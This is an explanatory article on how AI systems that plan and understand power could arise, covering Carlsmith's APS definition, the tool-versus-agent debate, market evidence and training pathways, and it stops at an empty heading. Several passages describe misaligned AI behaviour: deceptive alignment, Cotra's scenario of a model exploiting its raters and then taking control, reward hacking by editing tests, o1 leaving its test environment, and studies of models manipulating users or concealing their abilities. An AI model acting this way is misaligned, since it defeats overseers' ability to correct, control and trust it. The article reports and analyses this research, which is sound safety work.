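# How AI systems that plan ahead and understand power could arise: telling the scenarios apart

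## What is an advanced planning system, and what is a pathway to one?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it concerns AI systems that excel at tasks that bring influence in the world, make plans and act on them, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. This combination worries researchers because power helps with almost any goal. Unlike a leaking reactor or a collapsing bridge, such a system might work against the people trying to correct it if its goals were badly chosen.

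Researchers disagree about how such a system would come to exist. It could come from training a single large model, from software that links several models together, or from AI systems doing AI research. It might also need a technique that nobody has invented yet. The route matters in practice because a regulator who expects the first would watch large companies' training runs, while one who expects the second would also have to watch what customers build on top of models already on sale.

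### The three properties

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines APS systems as those with Advanced capability, agentic Planning and Strategic awareness. Several later papers build on this definition.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done very well, confer real power today. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or political strategy. A system that beat every human at hacking but was mediocre at everything else could qualify, so the definition does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, accepted that it would include some systems that pose little threat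 by themselves, and doubted that any threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger.

*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The system represents how its actions lead to outcomes and picks actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system counts as an agentic planner, whatever its internal machinery, if this description fits it closely enough to predict its behaviour.

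DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a planner by this standard, and so is its successor MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. Thermostats and forest fires are not planners, although both bring about a certain kind of outcome fairly reliably. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar is one. It carries out long, flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, but it is unclear whether it does anything close to weighing the long-term consequences of its moves.

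Language models are harder to classify because their output may not show whether they are planning. If a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of 2020, is given an opening line that announces an excellent business plan, it may well write one. That does not count as planning, because the model is not choosing its words to make a business succeed or to bring about anything else. Conversely, a model could be planning internally while it writes a poem, and a reader might not be able to tell from the poem.

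*Strategic awareness* means that the world model a system plans with is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith offered two questions as a rough test: what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off? A strategically aware system could answer them about as well as a person can. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board, and self-driving cars probably fail too. The system must also use this knowledge when it plans. A chatbot that writes a competent essay on why a switched-off machine cannot finish its work has the knowledge, but it would qualify only if that knowledge shaped plans of its own.

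### What the definition leaves open

Carlsmith also listed what the definition does not assume, which rules out several common objections. An APS system needs no explicit formula for its goals, and it need not maximise expected utility, the textbook model of rational choice in which an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or changeable, and it may have none until someone gives it a task. It can plan on some occasions and act by habit on others. It need not learn after release or rewrite itself, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is planning.

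An advanced planning system may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. Carlsmith kept to this view in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he treated an agent built from modules as one agent for the purposes of the argument.

The same essay tightened the planning condition by requiring that planning drive the system's behaviour on a given occasion. A language model may be able to plan without meeting this requirement. The system's later behaviour must also be coherent enough that it finishes the plan instead of turning to other priorities. And its goals must extend far enough into the future for gaining power to help achieve them. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little from breaking into a data centre, however useful the extra computers would be in principle. Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents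 already met many of these conditions. The essay treats separately whether seizing power would look worthwhile to such an agent, given its other options and the risk of failure.

Other writers use overlapping terms. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, matched agentic planning with "goal-directedness", the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods, and strategic awareness with "situational awareness", a model's recognition that it is a model and that it is being tested or used. Hadshar noted that the paired terms are not identical. A system that plans only within one short task meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning but is hardly goal-directed in Hadshar's sense. A model can also recognise that it is being tested without any useful understanding of how power works.

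### Property X, and the trouble with measuring it

All three APS properties come in degrees. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) tried to assess how much of them seven well-known systems have. They used the term "Property X" for a cluster of traits that includes agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness, long-range planning and close relatives such as choosing actions for their consequences. They treated capability as a separate axis. They compared this arrangement to electricity generation, where total output and carbon emissions per unit are separate quantities and the damage comes when both are high. Their aim was to help regulators steer developers towards capable systems with little of Property X.

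| System | What it does | Property X | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | None/low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow domain |
| Facial recognition | Identifies faces | None/low | No agency or strategic planning; might model emotions |
| Tesla's driving software | Steers a car | None/low | Plans briefly in a narrow domain; might model other drivers |
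| Simulated evolving nematode | Imitates a worm in an artificial environment | Low | Plans, with very limited strategic awareness |
| ChatGPT | Converses in text | Low/medium | No agency or strategic planning; might model users |
| CICERO | Plays the negotiation game Diplomacy | Medium | Plans strategically in a restricted domain |
| GATO | Handles many tasks, including games and robot control | High | Plans and shows strategic awareness within each of many domains |

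Matteucci and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement of systems as they stood in 2023. They expected other experts to give similar ratings, but conceded that the cluster had no agreed definition and that nobody had put it into a directly measurable form.

GATO, a DeepMind model, received the highest rating, a "high", but for awareness *within each domain*, such as a game. Carlsmith's strategic awareness concerns power over people and the real world, and GATO seems unlikely to answer the question about more computing power as well as a person would. The two schemes also seem to give different results for self-driving cars. Carlsmith counted various self-driving cars as planners, though not as strategically aware ones, while Tesla's software received the lowest rating that Matteucci and colleagues gave. Ratings like these depend heavily on whether the rater is considering planning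 in general or planning about power.

A later paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), grades agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy scale has six levels, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars because the field had no standard of its own. As a proxy for goal complexity, the paper suggests the length of the tasks an agent can reliably finish, judged by the effort a person would need. For tasks with many dependent steps, which researchers call *long-horizon tasks*, the time a skilled person would take is a usable measure. None of the four dimensions measures strategic awareness, Carlsmith's third property, so high scores on all of them would not show whether an agent has it.

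Another approach is to look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, noting that there was still no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the task guided the model's moves, rather than incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

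The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the key was a second goal, a habit, or a mistake. A failed run is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or may not be pursuing the goal. So Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid and several planned steps ahead. This is decent evidence of planning inside a language model, though in a toy world whose whole state the model could see. The experiment provides no evidence about strategic awareness.

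### How developers build today's systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training consists of adjusting these weights.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains the network to predict very large amounts of text or other data. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

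*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model attempts a task, receives a reward if the result is good, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or a computer program works. Developers have used such training to make models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that over the preceding year the later stages of training had begun to match and overtake general pretraining in their use of computing power.

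A *scaffold* is ordinary software around the finished model. It gives the model a goal, then repeatedly prompts it for an action, carries out that action and returns the result. It can add a memory, a web browser, or a way to hand sub-tasks to other copies of the model. None of this changes the model's weights, but it can greatly change what the whole system does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel pointed out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. If the model that wrote a business plan is put in a scaffold that places the orders, reads the sales figures and prompts it for a better plan each week, there is a fair case that the whole system plans, even though the model is the same.

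### Pathways, scenarios and forecasts

A *pathway* is a technical and economic route by which a kind of AI system comes to exist, such as developers training models by reinforcement learning on longer and longer software projects. A *scenario* is a described course of events, which may combine several pathways and has no probability attached unless someone states one. For example, one company might follow this pathway, obtain a system that can plan over months, and put it in charge of its research department. A *forecast* attaches a probability or a date to a defined outcome, such as a 30 percent chance that some company will own such a system by 2030 (the number is only for illustration).

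People often confuse scenarios with forecasts, especially when a scenario is vivid. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but can only lower the probability that events will match all of it. A forecast doesn't need a scenario. Carlsmith, for example, put the chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65 percent, without tying that estimate to any single pathway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents its capability forecasts separately from its four scenarios for 2030, which were developed with the OECD and range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

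The fullest recent list of pathways is the one in *From AGI to ASI*. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large organisations of human experts in virtually every field. They describe four routes from the first to the second:

- **Scaling:** developers keep adding computing power, data and model size. Nobody knows how reliably more of these will turn into new abilities.
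- **Paradigm shifts:** researchers find a substantially different architecture or way of learning, which is close to impossible to predict.
- **Multi-agent collectives:** many AI agents, organised from above or coordinating through something like a market, achieve together what none could alone. Such group effects are poorly understood.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds it up further. The process might explode or peter out, and history offers no precedent for fitting a model.

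The four pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others. Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from.

The list, however, assumes that human-level AI already exists, so it doesn't address how the first advanced planner arises. Either milestone could come first. An AI system with superhuman hacking ability that plans and understands power could be an APS system long before anyone builds AGI. A system with median human ability at everything would be AGI but would fail Carlsmith's first condition.

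Moving the starting point back changes what we have to explain under each heading. For scaling, the question is whether more training produces planning as well as greater skill. The first planner might be a collective whose parts cannot plan, whereas DeepMind's collectives consist of human-level agents. Recursive improvement could begin with systems that are good at AI research but unremarkable at other tasks. The importance of paradigm shifts depends on how far today's methods can go, and Genewein and colleagues still counted robust planning among the practical weaknesses of current models.

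## Would anyone have to build one on purpose?

A developer could follow any of these pathways and stop before the resulting system could plan or understand power. Carlsmith gave three reasons to doubt that developers will stop there. First, planning and strategic awareness are useful, so people will pay for them. Second, the available techniques may produce both even when a task needs neither. Third, both may appear as by-products of making a system more sophisticated.

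Carlsmith called all three "incentives", using the word in a broader sense than usual, and gave the example of flammable tables. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Carlsmith estimated an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives, in this broad sense, to build APS systems, assuming they become possible and affordable by 2070.

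### Why planners might appear

Planning is a general way to get a chosen result in complicated, unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error. Launching a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve such situations, and so do many of the smaller tasks within them, such as allocating a budget. Strategic awareness helps for similar reasons. Running a company's expansion requires knowing who can block it and what would change their minds. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

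Developers might also end up training planners for jobs that don't need one. Many useful tasks lack large sets of examples. Nobody has a million well-designed railway systems to train a model on, for instance. The most efficient way to automate such tasks may be to train one system that learns new work quickly, and the best way to get such a system may be to train a planner in varied environments and then adapt it to each job. Strategic knowledge is even harder to keep out of a model than planning, because developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it about politics, war and business.

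That knowledge may be harmless by itself, since it amounts to strategic awareness only if the system uses it to plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a translation system can draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate.

By-products are the hardest case to predict. A developer who optimises a system for a task very different from planning, such as predicting text, could produce one that makes plans internally, and might be unable to tell. A system might also infer a strategically important fact from data that looked harmless to its developers, or several modules might interact in ways that amount to planning.

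Drexler expected optimisation to push the other way, because the harder developers optimise a component for a bounded task, the less computation it can spend on anything else. The components of an automated AI laboratory would therefore have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a fair argument against ambitions unrelated to the task, but a much weaker one against planning, which isn't wasted computation if it improves the component's score.

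Carlsmith put most weight on usefulness, and thought it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems had no special advantage over other kinds. The by-product argument also depends partly on usefulness, because training keeps what improves results. Planning is therefore most likely to appear without anyone intending it where it is a good way to do the task. Researchers may also find a cheaper training method that doesn't produce planners, but customers who want a plan carried out will still want that, whatever the method.

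### Why they might not

Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level systems had reached when Carlsmith wrote. Perhaps no task that confers power will need them. Specialised systems may need less of both, and they can perform better than general ones, just as the best separate torch and camera are better than those in a phone.

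People often choose one general-purpose tool over several specialized ones, as they do with phones. Carlsmith noted that employers value generalists such as chief executives and flexible assistants, that a factory owner would rather not buy new robots for every new product, and that separate assistants for email, scheduling, travel and research are harder to coordinate than one who does everything. A well-coordinated group of specialists may also act as a general planner.

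Developers have reasons to avoid building AI systems that plan. If planning creates danger, that danger should lead some developers to choose other designs, though it will influence the less cautious ones less. Planning and strategic awareness may also go together with whatever would make an AI system's own welfare matter morally, and some developers may not want to create such a system. Carlsmith conceded that developers could widely ignore this moral concern.

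The AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might have reflected economic demand as well as the limits of engineering. Of the counter-arguments, this one has held up least well, given Carlsmith's own assessment of AI agents in 2025.

Carlsmith was also wary of assuming that machines will need the same abilities people use to do a task, and had the impression that such claims have a poor record. By 2021 machines could play StarCraft, write complex code and drive, all to some standard. They did the first two without clear signs of high-level planning and drove without much broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected the tasks to require these abilities. Similarly, squirrels bury nuts for the winter, but that isn't good evidence that they plan. Most of the 20 percent that Carlsmith left for weak incentives comes from the possibility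 that even tasks that seem to require a planner will not.

Coding has since complicated both sides' arguments. Models of GPT-3's generation wrote short programs without any clear sign of planning, but companies now sell coding agents that plan, test and revise across large projects. Planning may therefore be necessary for building a whole product even if it isn't for writing a ten-line program.

### Tools and agents

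The dispute over usefulness is older than Carlsmith's report, and people usually frame it as a choice between tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the distinction with Google Maps. The program works out which route scores best and displays it, while an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky expected tools to be extraordinarily useful and far safer, and thought they should be the default picture of AGI.

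Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) is the best-known reply. Branwen argued that tools would lose in the market because the people who must approve their suggestions would slow them down. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up part of a process. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, and machines come to do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

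1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*).

However large *k* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*. A trading system in which human checks take half the time can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, so a firm that drops the checks has a large advantage over one that keeps them. As the machine improves, a firm loses more by waiting for the checks. An owner may eventually accept a machine that is worse than a person in several respects to avoid the delay.

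People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

The pressure to remove people for the sake of speed is strong in trading but weak where waiting for results in the outside world takes most of the time, as another of Branwen's examples shows. Suppose a tool picks promising drug molecules and doctors decide which ones to test in patients. The trial takes years and the decision takes perhaps a week, so removing the doctors from the decision would save almost no time.

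Branwen also argued that agents would be more *intelligent* than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult other software gets more out of the same resources. And since an agent can always refrain from acting, a well-trained one should never do worse than a tool. But much of this "agency" is very different from what Carlsmith means by the word. It includes a network's choice of which parts of an image to process most closely, which requires no model of power.

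*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, considers someone who asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, though a person would still have to accept the plan.

Drexler argued that buyers value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A developer that can produce any service on request, including new ones, has no compelling reason to take on the harder and riskier job of building a self-modifying agent with broad goals. Curiosity and old ambitions might still lead people to build one, but Drexler held that military and economic competition do not call for it. In response to the concern that human oversight causes delay, he argued that people can guide and monitor automated research from outside its fastest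 loop, and that their oversight adds value in design work. He treated systems that act in the outside world as a separate problem.

The two positions are closer than they look. Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks, and Carlsmith observed that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents. An APS system doesn't have to be either. Drexler also conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it. The remaining disagreement is whether buyers want systems that pursue broad goals over long periods, or only planners that finish a set job and stop.

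### What companies have sold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators in October 2026, ahead of a sale of shares. Two of its three main products are agents, and the third is a platform on which customers build their own, according to the company's description quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

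Claude Code, first released in February 2025, plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, reads files, operates other programs and carries out multi-step office tasks. Anthropic reported that customers adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In September 2026, the company began merging Cowork with its chat product, so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task within one conversation. The same product can now act as either a tool or an agent, in Karnofsky's terms, depending on the user's request.

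Customers have paid for these agents. An investor page, inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Six months at Claude Code's February rate would bring in $1.25 billion, less than a tenth of that total. Agents probably account for a good deal more than this, because Claude Code was growing fast and many customers build agents on models they rent from Anthropic, but these figures can't show how much more.

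Demand looks weaker outside programming. Rijo reported that business users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average. One plausible explanation is that automatic tests catch many of a coding agent's mistakes with little effort, while nobody can take back an email that an office agent has sent to the wrong client.

So Branwen was right that customers would pay for machines that act as well as advise. But the products look much like Drexler's bounded services. A coding agent receives a job from a person, works on it and stops. In Anthropic's showcase example, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive for the Perseverance rover on Mars, a task that requires real planning but has a definite end. These sales don't show demand for systems that pursue open-ended goals or reason about power, but they are only weak evidence that such demand is absent, since customers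 can buy only what today's agents can do. A prospectus is also meant to attract investors, who may find the word "agent" more appealing than customers do.

Anthropic sees itself as cautious about the risks of AI, but it still sells agents. It is a public benefit corporation, and its filing names the responsible development of advanced AI as the public benefit it must weigh alongside shareholders' returns.

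### What a regulator could do about it

If developers build planners because customers pay for them, a government can influence that demand. It could license agents that run unattended, make owners liable for what their agents do, or ban agents from particular uses such as controlling weapons. Sellers advertise these products and buyers know what they have bought, which would help regulators find them. The main difficulty is that customers can build scaffolds themselves. Anthropic sells outside developers the same building blocks it uses for its own agents, so a rule that covered only agents sold as finished products would miss the ones that customers assemble.

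If the training method is what causes AI systems to plan ahead and understand power, then buyers want a system that does the job and don't care how it was trained. In that case, public funding for other training methods might achieve more than a ban.

Planners that arise as by-products of training would be much harder to regulate, because a company that sincerely decided never to build one could still train one by accident. Someone would then have to test every sufficiently capable model for planning, including models sold as chatbots or forecasting tools, and researchers have no established way of doing this.

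Agents can also arise both from demand and as a by-product of training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, claims that companies pursue agents because users want them, and that training a model to be more effective makes it more agent-like regardless. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This example doesn't separate the two causes, because OpenAI trained o1 to solve hard problems and persistence is part of what customers pay for.

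Even restrictions on demand might not last. According to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, another forum post, a policy of restricting agents while promoting language models as tools would probably not hold, because machine-learning researchers love making things and will make agents anyway. The tools would meanwhile keep getting better at planning, and the first influential agents could draw on all of that ability, the "overhang" of the title. One possible conclusion is that it would be better to speed up agents and slow down tools, so that agents arrive while there is less planning ability for them to draw on. Either policy would be hard to carry out now that companies sell agents and tools in one application.

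### Danger without a planner

One objection to emphasizing planning so heavily is that advanced capability could be catastrophic without it. An intelligence agency might have a system with superhuman skill at hacking and persuasion but no goals of its own. The agency's officers would supply the planning and strategic awareness by choosing the targets, deciding when to hide and responding to countermeasures. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, worked in roughly this way. People spent years planning the operation, and the program itself had almost no agency. Because this danger requires only advanced capability, the first of Carlsmith's three properties, it could arrive before any APS system does.

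In reply to a version of this worry, Carlsmith argued that AI systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. So it is harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. This reply is convincing for accidents, but it fails for the intelligence agency, whose officers will conceal what they are doing and resist anyone who interferes. Carlsmith did not claim to cover such cases, and presented the report as an account of one specific worry among many.

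Even if the officers and their machine together have all three properties, and the only change is where the planning happens, that change affects who can intervene. Courts, export controls and limits on access all work on people, and none requires anyone to discover what a neural network is planning. Officers also have to communicate with one another, which leaves traces. Drexler listed empowering bad actors among the risks of AI services, and suggested that the same services could help detect and resist them. A policy that banned agents and allowed tools would leave this danger in place.

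Human officers can direct only so many operations at once. Once they are the slowest part of the work, the agency can do more by handing some of their planning to the machine, which gives it the same motive as Branwen's trading firm.

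## How could training put planning inside a single model?

The most direct pathway requires only the kinds of training that developers already use. A company trains one network on text and then on longer and longer tasks, and the network learns to plan because planning helps it complete them. Nobody writes a planning program, and the plans exist only as patterns of activity inside the network, where they are hard to find.

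### A three-day job with one reward

Suppose a developer wants a model that can move an online shop's billing records to a new database. The job would take a skilled engineer about three days.

Developers first pretrain the system on text that includes database manuals, program code and engineers' accounts of migrations that went wrong. Predicting such text well requires some grasp of how databases behave and what tends to break, so the system develops a broad but patchy model of the world in which the job takes place.

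But pretraining gives a model little practice at such a job. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip-maker Nvidia, points out that pretraining data contains almost no records of AI agents at work. Models also usually read this data in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a software project can run to hundreds of thousands. Many developers have therefore added a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model reads whole projects, histories of changes and some transcripts of agents using tools. The model then imitates demonstrations of finished work. By this point it can attempt the migration, though it will probably fail.

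The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model gets a copy of the shop's systems and works for, say, 500 steps, each a command or an edit. Automatic tests check every customer's balance in the new database. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same job several times and gives each attempt a score of

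*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. All 500 steps of the successful attempt get the same credit, whether they rescued the project or wasted time.

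This reward favours planning because small mistakes add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't recover from an error, will complete 500 steps in about 0.7 percent of attempts. It can do much better by making a backup, trying the procedure on ten records before running it on a million, and checking what depends on a table before deleting it. Each of these means acting now because of what may happen later. Training strengthens such habits because they tend to come before a reward. It will also strengthen any other way of getting the reward, such as editing the tests.

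By the same arithmetic, this kind of reinforcement learning can improve a model only if the model already succeeds occasionally. At a success rate of 0.7 percent, only about one in twenty groups of eight attempts contains a success. In the other groups every reward is 0, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### Learned optimisation

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard description of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may sometimes do its own searching, comparing possible plans and picking those that do well by an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. They compared training to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced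 humans who make plans for many other purposes.

A network of limited size can't store the right response to every situation. A general procedure for working out responses takes less space and works better in unfamiliar cases. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected training on varied tasks to favour networks that learn to search. They expected penalties for long computation to discourage this, since searching takes time.

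The network's objective can differ from the training reward because training acts only on behaviour. On the billing job, a network that aims at accurate records behaves like one that aims at passing the tests, as long as accuracy is the only way to pass. The two behave differently when they can edit the tests.

Hubinger and colleagues also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change its objective. For this to happen, the network's objective must extend beyond the current task, and the network must understand that training could change that objective and expect this threat to end eventually. It would therefore need some strategic awareness.

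Learned optimisation is narrower than Carlsmith's agentic planning because it requires search and an explicit objective inside the network. A model could meet Carlsmith's definition through a large collection of learned habits.

### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest account of where this pathway might lead in her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She described a method called "human feedback on diverse tasks", in which a company trains one powerful network to master many difficult tasks at once, including software development, novel-writing and games. People's judgements of the network's work supply much of the reward. Cotra considered this the most straightforward way to build AI that could transform science and technology, because it needed very little innovation.

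In the scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, which works at a computer much like a remote employee. Cotra assumed that companies race each other, that the method scales far enough to automate research, and that Magma makes only basic efforts at safety, mostly by rewarding behaviour that looks good. Alex learns to plan because its tasks require it. It also learns a lot about the people who judge its work, because their judgements determine its reward.

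The people who rate a model's work sometimes make mistakes. If they prefer a report that hides a failed experiment, an honest report gets less reward. A model that can predict such mistakes gets more reward by exploiting them than by being honest, which Cotra called "playing the training game". In her scenario, a company called Magma then puts many copies of its model, Alex, to work on research that people can no longer follow. By then, taking control would serve the copies' goals better than obeying, whether those goals are reward or something else that training happened to produce.

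The weakest step in this argument is from exploiting the judges to taking control. Training rewards Alex for what happens during a task, and a model could become very good at pleasing its judges without aiming at anything beyond the task. Cotra's conclusion depends on the model having goals that extend past the task, and it isn't clear how often this kind of training would produce them.

Development since 2022 has followed much of the recipe. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent family of open models whose developers used the last part of training mainly to improve their performance on long-horizon agentic tasks. An important difference from the recipe is that automatic checks now supply much of the reward. A flattering report doesn't affect these checks, but they can miss problems in other ways, as the billing tests do if the model can edit them.

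There is also some evidence of the behaviour that worried Cotra. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies in which leading models flattered their users, manipulated people or concealed their abilities. The survey counts behaviour as deceptive if it creates false beliefs that benefit the system, whatever the intent. These studies therefore support Cotra's claim that training can produce deception, but they don't establish whether the models were following a long-range plan.

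### Plans inside game-playing networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure (*model-free* reinforcement learning). It played as if it planned, and in later tests such networks did better with extra time to compute.

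In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this type. They guessed that it might store two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's activity.

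The probes did far better than probes given only the board. When plotted on the board, their readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one that would. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

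A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's plans to see whether its behavior changed. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could move along either. The network normally chose the short path. When the researchers altered its activity to represent the long path, the player took that path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, and the box did so in 56 to 81 percent. Random alterations of similar size worked in only 4 to 34 percent.

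In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network held a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network had also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced some of the mechanism. Some parts of the network each represent pushes in one direction. The connections between them encode how each move changes a box's position, so the network had learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

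This is the best evidence so far that reward alone can produce a planner, but it comes from an eight-by-eight board that is always in full view and whose rules never change. Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment. They also didn't test whether the network had a goal other than the one it was trained on, the possibility that makes learned optimisation worrying.

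The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program to study how the network picks a move by itself (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's activity from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. Replacing the activity mattered most on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. The average effect there was enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Most other squares mattered much less. A probe could also identify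 the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

Leela's look-ahead is less surprising than the Sokoban network's because its developers trained it to match the choices of the search program, which gave it examples of what good search produces. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to matter, so their results can't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

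A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared in Leela's middle layers but was not its final choice. Look-ahead was working in these positions, but most of them called for sacrificing a piece, and the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves, it chose the right move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

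Finding a planner inside a network therefore doesn't show that the planner controls what the network does, as the condition Carlsmith added in 2025 requires. Tests of behaviour can also miss a planning ability that a small change to the network would bring out.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

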